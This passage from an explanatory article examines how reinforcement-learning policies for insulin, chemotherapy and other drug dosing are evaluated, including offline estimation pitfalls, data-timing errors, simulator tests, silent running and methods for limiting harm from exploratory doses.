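| 210 | 4, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 220 | 6, 8, 6, 10, 6 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

At 200 mg/dL the dose depends on the random seed, so clinicians should review that state before anyone relies on the policy. At 220 the five policies give the same dose only because of the upper limit. Without it, some would give 6 units and others 10. If the ward later raised the limit to 8, patients at 220 would get 6 or 8 units depending on which of the five policies the hospital had installed.

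Thirteen of the 25 final doses are at a limit. A policy choosing at random would put about 17 there, because two of the three permitted doses are limits. A more useful count is how often the limit changed the dose, which was seven times, always at 210 or above.

If the policy often reaches a limit, the range may be too narrow. That is the likely explanation if the ward's doctors usually give 6 units or more at 220 mg/dL. If they rarely do, the policy may be overvaluing high doses, or its reward may penalise high glucose too heavily compared with low glucose. If the policy often reaches the limit in only one or two of the five training runs, that suggests a problem with the policy, since all five had the same range. The policy may also reach the lower limit because of a simple data error. For example, if the software reads 10.5 mmol/L as 10.5 mg/dL, the patient's glucose will look extremely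 low.

When a mask forbids some doses, the software can still list the dose that would have had the highest value if every level were available. That list may be unreliable if the policy was trained with the mask on, because it had little basis for estimating the value of the forbidden doses.

The team should also change each input slightly. It can move glucose by 5 or 10 mg/dL, delete a laboratory value or make a reading an hour old, and count how often the dose changes by more than one level. It can also check whether the dose changes in the expected direction. If the policy recommends less insulin when glucose is higher and everything else is the same, the recommendation needs an explanation.

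A grid works well for three inputs but not for many. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, an insulin policy that uses more than 70 inputs. A grid with only three values of each would have over 10³³ states. The team would have to start from real patients' records and vary a few inputs at a time, which could miss unusual combinations.

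Some policies are simple enough to list in full. The policy in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) sorts hospital patients into 60 states and guides the daily decision whether to give a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. It leaves the decision to clinicians in 36 states, recommends what most clinicians already do in 22, and recommends the opposite in two. A doctor could read the whole policy in a few minutes. With so few states, however, patients who differ in ways that matter may end up in the same one.

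### Estimating results from old records

A dose map contains no outcomes. To estimate how patients would do on the policy's doses, researchers usually turn to historical records, and *fitted Q-evaluation* is a well-established way of doing so. It trains a model Q to predict the total future reward after a given dose in a given state, assuming that the policy chooses every later dose. For each recorded hour, the program computes a target:

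target = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the dose that the policy would propose in the recorded next state, s′. The program moves its predictions towards the targets, recalculates the targets from the new predictions, and repeats. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction for patients' first hours, using the policy's doses. Unlike Q-learning, which looks for the dose with the highest value at each step, this method only evaluates a fixed policy.

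Suppose a doctor gave 3 units at 190 mg/dL and the patient's glucose was 200 an hour later. If the policy would propose 8 units at 200, the target depends on the value of 8 units at that level, whatever the doctor did next. That value has to come from other patients. Suppose the records contain 700 patients who received 3 units at 200 mg/dL and 10 who received 8. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average outcome is about 0.02 for 3 units and about 0.16 for 8. With no examples of 8 units, the estimate would rely entirely on extrapolation.

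These errors tend to make the policy look better than it is, because training favours doses whose values are overestimated, and an evaluation on the same records is likely to repeat the overestimate. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) stresses that the records need enough examples of different clinician decisions.

Even with plenty of examples, the records may not show why doctors chose each dose. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that these methods assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It says this is rarely true. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* adds that conservative Q-learning can't remove the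 bias from unmeasured confounding.

Any fault in the reward also affects the estimate. *ABC'S of AI* examines a vasopressor policy that lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell. Counting only those two terms and ignoring the discount, 20 dose reductions would cancel out a death. A worse treatment could therefore rank first even if the estimate of this reward is accurate.

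### How reliable are the estimates?

Researchers can check an estimate of a policy's performance on real patients only by putting the policy into use. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024), in *EpiCare*, avoided this problem by simulating eight invented diseases with 16 possible treatments. For each disease they generated 131,072 courses of treatment from a simulated randomised trial and trained several kinds of policy on them. They then used five common evaluation methods to predict how each policy would perform, and compared the predictions with its results on 1,000 new simulated courses. Most of these methods weight recorded outcomes by selection probability.

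*EpiCare* reports that none of the five methods it tested can be trusted to predict how well a policy will do. This is discouraging because its data were easier to interpret than hospital records. The simulated trial chose treatments by a weighted random draw, so no doctor's unrecorded judgement could bias the data. Some of the learned policies outperformed a simulated standard of care, but only with far more data than most medical studies have. The treatments in *EpiCare* are separate options, not doses of one drug, so the errors for a dosing policy could be larger or smaller.

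The diuretic study is a more careful example from since then. Its researchers chose the policy's settings by averaging over ten random splits of the 2015–2018 admissions, then tested the final policy on the 2019 admissions. They used four evaluation methods and calculated an effective sample size, which falls when few records resemble what the policy would do. Among stays that included one of the two disputed states, they estimated that the policy would cut mortality from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Because the policy follows or defers to clinicians in the other 58 states, the records contain many examples of what it recommends. The estimate still depends on the assumption that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices in the two disputed states.

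### Errors from grouping records by time

Two studies from 2026 found that grouping patient records into equal time intervals when preparing the data can make a policy worse while making its estimated results look better. Hospital staff take readings and change doses at irregular times, but most researchers group the records into intervals, often of four hours, so that each has one state and one dose. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had changed the timing of their data in this or a similar way.

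Suppose the insulin patient's glucose averages 150 mg/dL from 8:00 to 10:00. At 10:20 it is 230, and at 10:35 the nurse raises the infusion from 2 units to 4. By noon glucose is down to 170, and the average for 10:00 to 12:00 is 200. Many studies would pair that average with the higher dose because both belong to the same interval. But the average includes readings taken after the nurse raised the dose, so the program learns to choose doses using information that wasn't available at 10:35.

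Tang, Yao and colleagues examined this error in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the sepsis papers they checked, including their own earlier work. In their simulations, a policy trained with the error gave too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left mortality unchanged. Correcting the error lowered simulated mortality by 8% to 10%. If the test records have the same misalignment, the policy scores well in retrospective tests despite the error.

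They correct this by shifting the doses by one interval, so that each dose is paired with the state from the interval before. In the example, the higher dose would be paired with the average of 150, and the later average of 200 would become its outcome. This stops future information from leaking into the decision, but the data now appear to show that someone doubled the insulin at 150 mg/dL and glucose then rose to 200.

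Frost and colleagues measured how often this second problem arises in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Staff raised the rate after a high reading 39,342 times, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and lowered or stopped the infusion after a low reading 2,049 times, with a median delay of 8 minutes. With delays this short, the reading and the response usually fall in the same interval. Even one-hour intervals reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and longer intervals reversed more. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose. The shift is still the right choice for grouped data, but it can't restore the order of events within an interval.

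To see what this does to a policy, Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, 6 for choosing when to stop training, and 6 for the final test. A moderately good policy stood in for the clinician and made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. It generated 10 million ten-minute steps, or about 190 years of treatment. The team prepared these records in four ways and trained three algorithms on each version: conservative Q-learning, the related implicit Q-learning, and behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded doses. They trained each combination 50 times with different seeds, then ran the policies in the simulator with irregular decision times.

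| Timing of the training records | Result in the simulator | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original, irregular | Both Q-learning methods clearly beat the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Every ten minutes | Only implicit Q-learning beat the clinician, and modestly | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour averages | No policy beat the clinician | Far too high |
| Four-hour averages | Every policy did worse than the clinician | Far too high |

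Policies trained on grouped records did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted that they would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as the simulated clinician, but they only matched it or did worse. A team that had only these estimates would have had good reason to ask for a clinical trial.

The ten-minute version failed in a different way. It splits a dose that lasted an hour into six decisions, so the policy is trained as if it could correct the dose ten minutes later. In use, that dose might run for two hours. An insulin policy trained on hourly decisions could have the same problem on a ward where nurses are sometimes late.

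The effect may differ in size in hospitals. The simulated clinician's timing did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. The policies also received only glucose, the infusion rate, the time of day and carbohydrate intake, so they had few other inputs to compensate for the information that averaging removed. The accurate estimates came from 190 years of data in which no doctor had unrecorded reasons for a dose, so a hospital can't expect the same accuracy just from keeping the original times.

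Shorter intervals may be a partial remedy. Sun and Tang (2026) compared interval lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They got the best overall performance and stability with intervals of one or two hours instead of the usual four, but only in one of their two training set-ups. They evaluated the policies on historical records, so their ranking also has the weaknesses of retrospective evaluation.

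### Testing in a simulator

A simulator can expose a misleading estimate because each dose the policy chooses affects the simulated patient's later glucose readings, which the policy must then respond to. The ward should test the complete system in the simulator, including the mask, the separate check and any exploration. The tests should also include problems that occur in practice, such as late decisions, interrupted infusions and inaccurate glucose readings. For example, if the dose map shows that a reading 10 mg/dL too high raises the proposed dose from 3 units to 4, the simulator can show whether the extra unit leads to low glucose.

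*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned policy for dosing abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug, in a simulator fitted to the records of 32 patients. Each month, the policy uses a blood marker called PSA to decide whether to give the drug. An existing rule pauses treatment when PSA falls below half its starting value and resumes it when PSA returns to the starting value. In the simulator, the average time before the cancer progressed was 29.6 months with the rule and 50.4 months with the learned policy.

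Random errors of up to about 20% in the PSA reading removed much of the learned policy's benefit and left the existing rule barely better than continuous treatment. When Xie and colleagues included such errors in training, the resulting policy performed almost as well with errors as without. A team developing an insulin dosing policy could likewise include errors in the glucose readings used for training.

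Xie and colleagues also note that researchers have tested similar cancer policies only in the models used to train them. They therefore varied how fast the simulated tumours grew and how strongly the two kinds of cancer cell competed. A policy trained to withstand such changes did much better than the ordinary policy when these properties changed, and almost as well when they did not.

All these tumours still followed the same equations. A simulator can't produce a response that its designers left out, such as the natural sleep in Moore and colleagues' propofol study.

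### Comparing the doses with clinicians' doses

Experts can compare a policy's proposed doses with what they would have given, and the GLUCOSE study did this more thoroughly than most. Its policy recommends a whole number of units of insulin each hour for the first day after heart surgery. Desman and colleagues trained it with a version of conservative Q-learning on 5,228 patients from one hospital, then tested it on 920 others from that hospital and 649 from a multi-hospital database. They excluded 4,838 patients from that database because their records did not give exact drug doses.

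They trained 200 policies and kept the one with the best fitted Q-evaluation result on the 920 test patients, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Its estimated value was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. Choosing the best of 200 favours a policy that did well on those patients by chance, so the result from the other hospitals is more informative. There, the estimated value was −0.63 for the policy and −1.02 for the clinicians. The estimated advantage therefore fell from 1.29 to 0.39, though some of the fall may come from differences between hospitals.

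The scores also depend on a debatable reward. A glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL is worth 0.2 points, while 110, which is within the normal target range, is worth about −0.3. Anything below 70 is worth −1, so a glucose of 30 is penalized no more than 69. A glucose of 220 has the same penalty. Desman and colleagues also capped all doses, including the recorded ones, at 10 units per hour. If a patient received 15 units, the program learned from the result as if the dose had been 10.

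Two endocrinologists then chose hourly doses for 20 patients, ten from each source. They could see each patient's whole record, including later glucose readings, while GLUCOSE had only the information available at each hour. The table gives the average distance from the endocrinologists' doses, in units per hour.

| Source of the doses | Original hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
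| Senior intensive-care doctors | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensive-care doctors | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 | 2.28 |
| Clinicians who had treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |

GLUCOSE's doses were significantly closer to the endocrinologists' doses than the treating clinicians' were. Its differences from the other three groups, who also had the whole record, could be due to chance. Two other doctors, who did not know whose doses they were reading, rated GLUCOSE's doses as at least comparable to the human ones for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

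This is good evidence that the doses usually look sensible to specialists, but not that patients would do better, because no patient received them and the endocrinologists never saw the results of their own doses. The average distance of 1.9 units per hour is also large, given that the average recorded dose at the original hospital was 2.2. An average distance counts a dose 2 units too high the same as one 2 units too low, and it can hide a rare, dangerous proposal. A more basic problem is that the test would penalize a policy that improved on the experts, because such a policy would have to disagree with them somewhere.

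Desman and colleagues also report that patients spent the most time with glucose in range when their clinicians' doses matched the policy's. Doses matched exactly 27.3% of the time at the original hospital and 20.3% elsewhere. Desman and colleagues suggest that following the policy more closely could improve control, but easy cases would produce the same pattern. A patient with stable glucose needs little insulin, so the clinician and the policy both choose a low dose, and glucose stays in range.

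### Running silently beside clinicians

In *silent running*, the software receives live data and records its proposals, but the ward staff don't see them and treat patients as usual. Desman and colleagues call for a period of silent running before any clinical trial of GLUCOSE.

A silent period can reveal problems that historical records can't, such as laboratory results that arrive an hour late, a glucose meter that sends the wrong units, or software that looks up another patient's dose range. The team can count, among its own patients, how often inputs are missing and how often doses reach the limits. Because nobody will receive the doses, the team can also leave exploration on and check that exploratory doses come up as often as their recorded probabilities imply.

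Reviewers can ask the clinician about a disagreement while the clinician still remembers the reason for the dose. In the GLUCOSE data, the largest disagreements were at a glucose of about 140 mg/dL. At the original hospital, clinicians gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin in these cases, and the policy recommended 1.8. The clinicians may have been giving too much insulin, or they may have known something that wasn't in the records. Reviewers can't tell which from old records, but they might find out by asking the clinician the same day.

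Silent running still can't show what the policy's doses would do, because the clinicians' doses determine what happens to the patient. It can also make a policy look more cautious than it is. Suppose the nurse keeps the infusion at 3 units, glucose stays at 210 mg/dL, and the policy would choose 6. Because a rule prevents it from changing the dose by more than one level, the policy proposes 4 every hour. If the ward were following the policy, the patient would get 4 units in the first hour and 6 in the second. To detect this increase, the team has to simulate several consecutive hours from the recorded states.

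Detecting rare errors takes a long silent period. If reviewers find no dangerous dose among 1,000 independent proposals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. On a ward with 20 patients on hourly insulin, that rate would produce more than one dangerous proposal a day on average. Proposals for the same patient are also not independent, so 1,000 proposals for a few patients provide less evidence than 1,000 for many. The team should base the length of the silent period on the number of different patients, and include some with failing kidneys and some on steroids.

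## Exploring on patients within the range

If the ward's doctors nearly always choose 3 units of insulin per hour for a patient at 190 mg/dL, neither their records nor a period of silent running can reliably show whether 4 units would be better. To find out, the hospital has to give someone 4 units, so it must decide when it may choose a patient's dose partly to learn from it. All numbers for the insulin patient are illustrative.

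### The case for and against exploratory doses

Never exploring can leave every future patient on the worse dose. It is easy to estimate roughly how much patients could lose while the software finds out which dose is better. Suppose outcomes at each dose have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true difference between 3 and 4 units is 0.1, and the software proposes 3 units 80% of the time and 4 units 10% of the time. It then needs to give 4 units about 220 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 4 units is the worse dose, patients lose 22 points of reward in total. That loss could mean slightly worse glucose for many people or a severe episode for a few, and only the first would be acceptable.

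The argument against exploring is that patients bear the risk and seldom benefit. One exploratory dose contributes 1/220 of the answer, and the patient will probably have gone home before anyone knows the answer. In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that exploring on patients can be unethical because it can cause avoidable harm.

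An exploratory dose is easiest to justify when clinicians don't know which dose is better and staff can quickly correct a bad result. An hour at 4 units could meet both conditions if the policy's estimated value is 0.98 for 4 units and 1.00 for 3 units, and both estimates are uncertain. Two units is harder to defend if its estimated value is 0.90 and that estimate is nearly certain, because staff would learn little and the patient would probably do worse. Being within the range is therefore not enough reason to try a dose.

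Exploring for the sake of later patients is research, so it normally needs an ethics committee's approval and the patient's consent. The consent form should explain that the dose may be chosen at random, and list the possible doses and the probability of each. A patient who declines should get the ward's ordinary insulin protocol. Many intensive-care patients can't consent, so the study must either obtain a lawful substitute for their consent, such as a relative's agreement, or exclude them.

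An independent committee should also compare outcomes by dose while the study is running. Once it is clear which dose is better, the committee should end the exploration, because exploring further would give some patients the worse dose without producing new information.

Consent can't replace a safe design, because few patients could judge whether an algorithm explores carefully. Researchers have proposed several mathematical methods for limiting the harm, and these methods differ in what they constrain.

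### A limit on average toxicity

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, designed a method called SEEDA for early cancer trials. Each patient receives one dose, which either works or doesn't, and either causes serious harm or doesn't. SEEDA tries to make treatment work for as many patients as possible while satisfying:

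P( average toxicity over all n patients ≤ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the highest acceptable rate of serious harm, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The guarantee relies on an assumed curve for the toxicity of each dose k:

toxicity of dose k = bₖᵃ

The number bₖ is fixed in advance, lies between 0 and 1, and rises with the dose. The only unknown is a, which all the doses share, so a result at one dose changes the estimated toxicity of every other dose. This reduces the number of patients needed if the curve has the right shape. If toxicity jumps at one dose, good results at lower doses could make that dose look safer than it is.

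SEEDA begins by trying every dose once, including the highest. Before each later patient, it estimates a and makes a list of admissible doses. It then picks from this list by applying the upper confidence bound method to the doses' effectiveness. A dose is admissible if:

bₖ^(â + α) ≤ θ

Here â is the estimate of a, and α is a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Because bₖ is below 1, adding the margin makes the dose look less toxic. Suppose â is 1, the limit is 35%, and a dose has an estimated toxicity of 45%. An α of 0.5 lowers that figure to 30%, which admits the dose, but an α of 0.1 lowers it only to 42%, which excludes it.

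The method therefore allows the most doses at the start, when it has the least data. Shen and colleagues describe the admissible doses as ones that meet the limit with high confidence, but their proofs show instead that safe doses rarely drop off the list and that unsafe ones are likely to drop off only after enough patients have been treated. However, the expected number of patients on unsafe doses has an upper bound that doesn't grow with the size of the trial.

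In the main simulation, six doses had true toxicities of 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%, and the limit was 35%. The drug worked in 60% of patients from the third dose upwards, so the third and fourth doses were the best safe choices. Shen and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials, each with 300 groups of three patients. The average toxicities in the table follow from the share of patients at each dose.

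| Design | Patients given a dose above the limit | Average toxicity | Trials recommending the third or fourth dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEDA | 17% | 20% | 95% |
| SEEDA-Plateau, which assumes that benefit levels off | 16% | 20% | 97% |
| Upper confidence bound, ignoring toxicity while exploring | 45% | 32% | 94% |
| Continual reassessment method | 63% | 36% | 34% |

The third row shows that a limit on average toxicity can be weak. That method did not account for toxicity while exploring, and nearly half of its patients received a dose above the limit, yet its average toxicity was below 35%. SEEDA did much better than its constraint requires, but about 155 of its 900 patients still received an unsafe dose.

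The comparison with the continual reassessment method is less informative. That method normally selects the dose whose toxicity is closest to the target, so with a target of 35% it would normally select a dose with 45% toxicity over one with 20%. The simulated trials were also very large, whereas Yuan's simulated first trials of cancer drugs had between 24 and 60 patients.

In another test, based on a published dose-response dataset with simulated toxicity, SEEDA gave each of the two unsafe doses to 0.33% of patients. That is one group in 300, so those patients probably received the dose only because SEEDA tries each dose once. On the insulin ward, trying each dose once would mean giving somebody 10 units per hour. A ward would have to apply its dose range before the first trial rather than rely on SEEDA to identify dangerous doses.

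### Starting from doses already known to be safe

A stricter approach limits the result of every dose. Demirel, Celik and Tekin, in *ESCADA* (2022), developed such a method for the insulin that people with type 1 diabetes take before meals. It is a *bandit* algorithm, which treats each dose as a separate decision and does not model how one dose affects the next. The constraint applies to glucose two and a half hours after eating:

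70 ≤ f(z, d) ≤ 180 mg/dL, for every meal

Here f is the patient's true response, d is the dose, and z consists of the meal's carbohydrate content and the patient's glucose before the meal. The target is 112.5 mg/dL.

The software starts with a set of doses known to be safe. For each dose, a statistical model predicts the glucose after the meal, with a confidence interval. The software then adds a new dose to the set if the resulting glucose must fall within the limits, given the interval for a dose already in the set and the fastest rate at which glucose can change with the dose.

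Suppose 6 units is safe and would lead to a glucose between 130 and 150 mg/dL, and each extra unit changes glucose by at most 15 mg/dL. Eight units would then lead to a glucose between 100 and 180, so the software can add 8 to the doses it treats as safe. It can't add 9, because 9 units could lead to a glucose anywhere from 85 to 195. The rule is too cautious here, since more insulin would not raise glucose to 195.

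The software keeps the safe doses whose intervals contain the target and proposes the one whose predicted glucose is closest to the target. If no interval contains the target, it proposes the safe dose with the widest interval, to learn as much as possible.

Demirel and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no proposed dose ever breaks the limits. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the average, but it requires a safe starting set for every kind of meal and a correct maximum rate of change. If the patient's glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, 8 units could take it from 130 to 50, and the software would have counted that dose as safe. The guarantee covers the underlying response but not random variation around it, so a single reading can still be too low.

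The researchers tested the method on 30 virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator, with 30 meals per patient and 15 consecutive doses for each meal. A dose calculator based on a simple formula supplied the starting doses. They used it once with ordinary settings that sometimes gave unsafe doses, and once with settings they had tuned for each patient.

| Source of doses | Glucose below 70 | Glucose above 180 | Average glucose (mg/dL) |
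|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculator | 6.1% | 14.3% | 144 |
| ESCADA, starting from the ordinary calculator | 0.3% | 1.5% | 122 |
| Tuned calculator | 0.2% | 0% | 124 |
| ESCADA, starting from the tuned calculator | 0.07% | 0.2% | 116 |

ESCADA greatly improved on a poor starting point, although its guarantee did not apply there. When it started from the tuned calculator, it brought average glucose closer to the target, but the total share of results outside the limits stayed about the same. Most of the safety in that case came from the people who had tuned the calculator. Safety on a ward would similarly depend on the clinicians who set the dose range.

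Demirel and colleagues also tested a version that uses Thompson sampling, which explores by random draws. Its glucose results were similar, but it could propose different doses for the same meal with the same history. They prefer ESCADA partly because it always proposes the same dose in that case. A nurse would still need the patient's full dosing history to predict the next dose, because every meal updates the model.

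ESCADA is also easier to defend ethically than exploration on the insulin ward. It learns a separate model for each person, so someone who takes an exploratory dose at breakfast gets better doses at later breakfasts. So far this argument applies only to virtual patients. Demirel and colleagues did not run online experiments in the clinic, which they consider hazardous and ethically difficult.

### A budget for each patient

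In sepsis or HIV, the outcome depends on many treatment decisions in a row, and a limit on each result may be impossible to define. Xu and colleagues instead limit how much a patient can be expected to lose through exploration over the whole course of treatment. They compare each dose with a *baseline policy*, which chooses doses using cautious estimates from all the data so far. The constraint is:

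Σ max( V(s) − Q(s, a), 0 ) ≤ η, summed over the patient's decisions so far

V(s) is the expected long-term value of following the baseline from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected value of giving dose a now and then following the baseline. V(s) − Q(s, a) is therefore the patient's expected loss from the dose, and η is the exploration budget. Because the formula counts negative losses as zero, a good dose later can't make up for a bad one earlier. The constraint has to hold for all patients at every decision, with probability at least 1 − δ.

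Suppose the baseline gives our insulin patient 3 units, and the values are 1.00 for 3 units, 0.98 for 4 and 0.90 for 2. An hour at 4 units lowers the value by 0.02, and an hour at 2 units lowers it by 0.10. A budget of 0.2 would allow ten hours at 4 units or two hours at 2 units.

The true values are unknown, so the software uses the largest plausible loss. If the baseline could be worth as much as 1.02 and 4 units as little as 0.88, it counts a loss of 0.14 against the budget for an hour at 4 units. It returns to the baseline once the total exceeds half the budget, which here happens after one exploratory hour. The other half is a reserve in case the last exploratory dose caused a large loss.

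The reserve is large enough only if no single dose can use up more than half the budget. If the software could propose 10 units, with a value of −0.20, one hour would use up 1.20, so the budget would have to be at least 2.4. Within the range of 2 to 4 units, the largest loss is 0.10, which is half the budget of 0.2. The clinicians' dose range can therefore make the assumption plausible when it would otherwise be false.

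Earlier methods limited the average loss over all patients. If the permitted loss is 0.02 per patient, the unused loss from 100 patients on the baseline adds up to 2.0, and the software may incur all of it on the next patient. Xu and colleagues point out that existing methods concentrate exploration in this way. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) also requires every episode to do nearly as well as a baseline. It assumes that the developers have either a safe baseline policy or data from one.

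If the software always explores from the first hour until a patient's exploration budget runs out, it never learns about conditions that arise later in a stay. To avoid this, it records the patient's state when exploration stopped and resumes only when a later patient reaches the same state. The exploration done on several patients then adds up to one complete course. Whether the nurse's patient gets exploratory doses can therefore depend on where the software stopped exploring with an earlier patient.

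The proof that this method learns efficiently assumes that patients can get from any state to any other, under any policy, within half the length of an episode on average. This is unrealistic in medicine because patients who die don't return to an earlier state, and a good insulin policy should hardly ever let glucose fall to 40 mg/dL. The limit on expected loss depends less directly on this assumption, but it applies only to the average, so a policy can meet it while an individual patient has a very bad outcome by chance.

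In a sepsis simulation based on intensive-care records, the method met its constraint most of the time, while two less restricted methods broke it much more often. It learned at a similar rate to both. The HIV simulation measured the highest total reward reached over 1,000 simulated patients:

| Method | Highest total reward (millions) |
|---|---|
| Budget of 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Budget of 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
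| Budget of 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative Q-learning, always cautious | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Epsilon-greedy Q-learning | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that planned exploration improves on always being cautious. Their results support this only weakly. The gain is at most about 2%, planned exploration did worse than the cautious method at one of the three budgets, and a larger budget did not reliably help. If the benefit in a real hospital were this small, it would be hard to justify asking patients to take any extra risk.

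### Participants against future patients

In a trial that compares doses, exploration is the whole purpose, and a learning method can only change how many people receive each dose. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, use one Thompson sampler for efficacy and another for safety, and combine their draws:

score = w · efficacy + (1 − w) · safety

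Clinicians choose the weight w given to efficacy, and safety gets the remaining 1 − w. Suppose one dose scores 0.9 for efficacy and 0.3 for safety, and a milder dose scores 0.6 and 0.7. With w at 0.5, the milder dose scores higher overall, 0.65 to 0.60. With w at 0.7, the stronger dose does, 0.72 to 0.63. Kanrar and colleagues suggest a higher w for cancer drugs, where patients may accept more side effects, and a lower one for skin conditions. But no value of w sets a safety limit, because a large enough benefit can outweigh poor safety. Kanrar and colleagues stress that human oversight is still essential.

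In simulated trials with 200 participants, a placebo and three doses, Thompson sampling that considered only efficacy gave participants less safe treatment than assigning everyone at random with equal probability. The combined method was the safest but lost some efficacy.

Kanrar and colleagues also recommend that every group, including placebo, keep a selection probability of at least 10%. With four groups, no treatment can then have a probability above 70%, however good its results are. This floor, together with the recorded probabilities, keeps later estimates of each dose's effect reliable even if the model behind the choices was wrong. It makes the trial easier to audit, but it also means that some participants receive a treatment that already looks inferior.

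The same conflict appears in Yuan's policy for first trials of cancer drugs. During training, the policy gained 1 point if the trial ended with the correct dose and lost 1 if it ended with a wrong one. Yuan trained one version that also lost 0.05 points for each severe toxic reaction and one without this penalty, using two learning rates for each, and compared them with four conventional designs in simulation.

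| | Trials that selected the correct dose | Patients treated above the acceptable toxicity | Severe toxic reactions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the toxicity penalty | 56–57% | 18–19% | 6.5–7.0 |
| Policy without the penalty | 60–61% | 32–36% | 9.1–9.8 |
| Conventional designs | 59–60% | 27–29% | 8.2–8.4 |

Compared with the conventional designs, the penalty spared about one participant in ten from an overly toxic dose, but about three more trials in a hundred ended with the wrong dose. Later patients may be worse off as a result, though the risk is reduced in one respect because the penalised policy chose too high a dose less often, in 16% to 17% of trials against 21% to 23%.

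The penalty does not guarantee patients' safety. Yuan's policy had no separate rule against overdosing, while the conventional designs had their own safety rules. The policy also stopped trials early by mistake in 2% to 4% of cases, compared with under 1% for the conventional designs. Yuan suggests setting the penalty from a stated safety criterion, which would require a committee to decide openly how many toxic reactions a more accurate result is worth.

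### Planned dose changes in real patients

CURATE.AI is a dosing tool that doctors have used to vary doses deliberately in real patients, though it does not use reinforcement learning. The review *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer* explains that it tries a range of doses in one patient and fits a quadratic curve to the results:

response = c₀ + c₁ · dose + c₂ · dose²

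The response might be the level of a tumour marker, a substance in the blood that tends to rise as a cancer grows. The software recommends the dose with the best predicted response and recalibrates the curve when the patient's condition or treatment changes.

A quadratic has three unknowns, so fitting one requires measurements at three or more different doses. With exactly three, the curve passes through every measurement, so the fit can't be used to estimate the measurement error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tumour marker falls by 10% at 80% of the usual dose, by 14% at 90%, and by 12% at the full dose. The curve puts the best dose at about 92% of the usual one. If the last measurement had been a fall of 16%, the best dose would be 105%, higher than any the patient has tried. Because one blood test can move the recommendation this far, a limit set by doctors matters a great deal.

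*Personalized dose selection platform for patients with solid tumors* (Blasiak, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports a feasibility trial of the tool. The trial's protocol, *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, describes adults with metastatic cancer who were starting palliative treatment based on capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug. The tool used only each patient's own tumour markers and past doses. The trial mainly tested whether doctors could use the tool successfully, not whether patients lived longer.

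The National University of Singapore, which developed the tool with local clinicians, reported that clinicians in the 10-patient trial accepted close to 97% of the recommended doses (NUS, 2022). This figure covers only the decisions in which doctors considered the recommendation. By 2022, they had considered it in 27 of 40 dosing decisions and accepted it in 26. They did not consider it in the other 13 because there was too little time before the first dose or the patient's medical situation was too complicated.

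Blasiak and colleagues say that the physicians helped select the tool's data and set its boundaries, and suggest that this may partly explain the high acceptance. According to Clinical Research News' *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions* (2025), the trial had only three designated clinician-investigators. High acceptance in such a small group shows that the boundaries suited these doctors, but it is weak evidence of how others would respond.

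The same article quotes Dean Ho, one of the researchers, describing each patient's first doses as a structured calibration process. These doses are exploratory because they are partly for learning, but a doctor can know the plan beforehand, unlike the result of a random draw. The patient who receives the doses may also benefit from the curve. Both features make this exploration easier to explain in a consent form than an hourly random draw between 2, 3 and 4 units of insulin.

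NUS reported that only some patients received doses about 20% lower on average, a limit that the headline of EMJ's *AI Digital Twins Personalise Chemo Dosing, Reducing Drug Use by 20%* leaves out. Lower doses may well mean fewer side effects, but the trial had no comparison group on standard dosing, so it can't show whether they controlled the cancer as well. EMJ calls for randomised trials, which could compare patients on these doses with similar patients on standard ones.

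## Clinician review of each proposed dose

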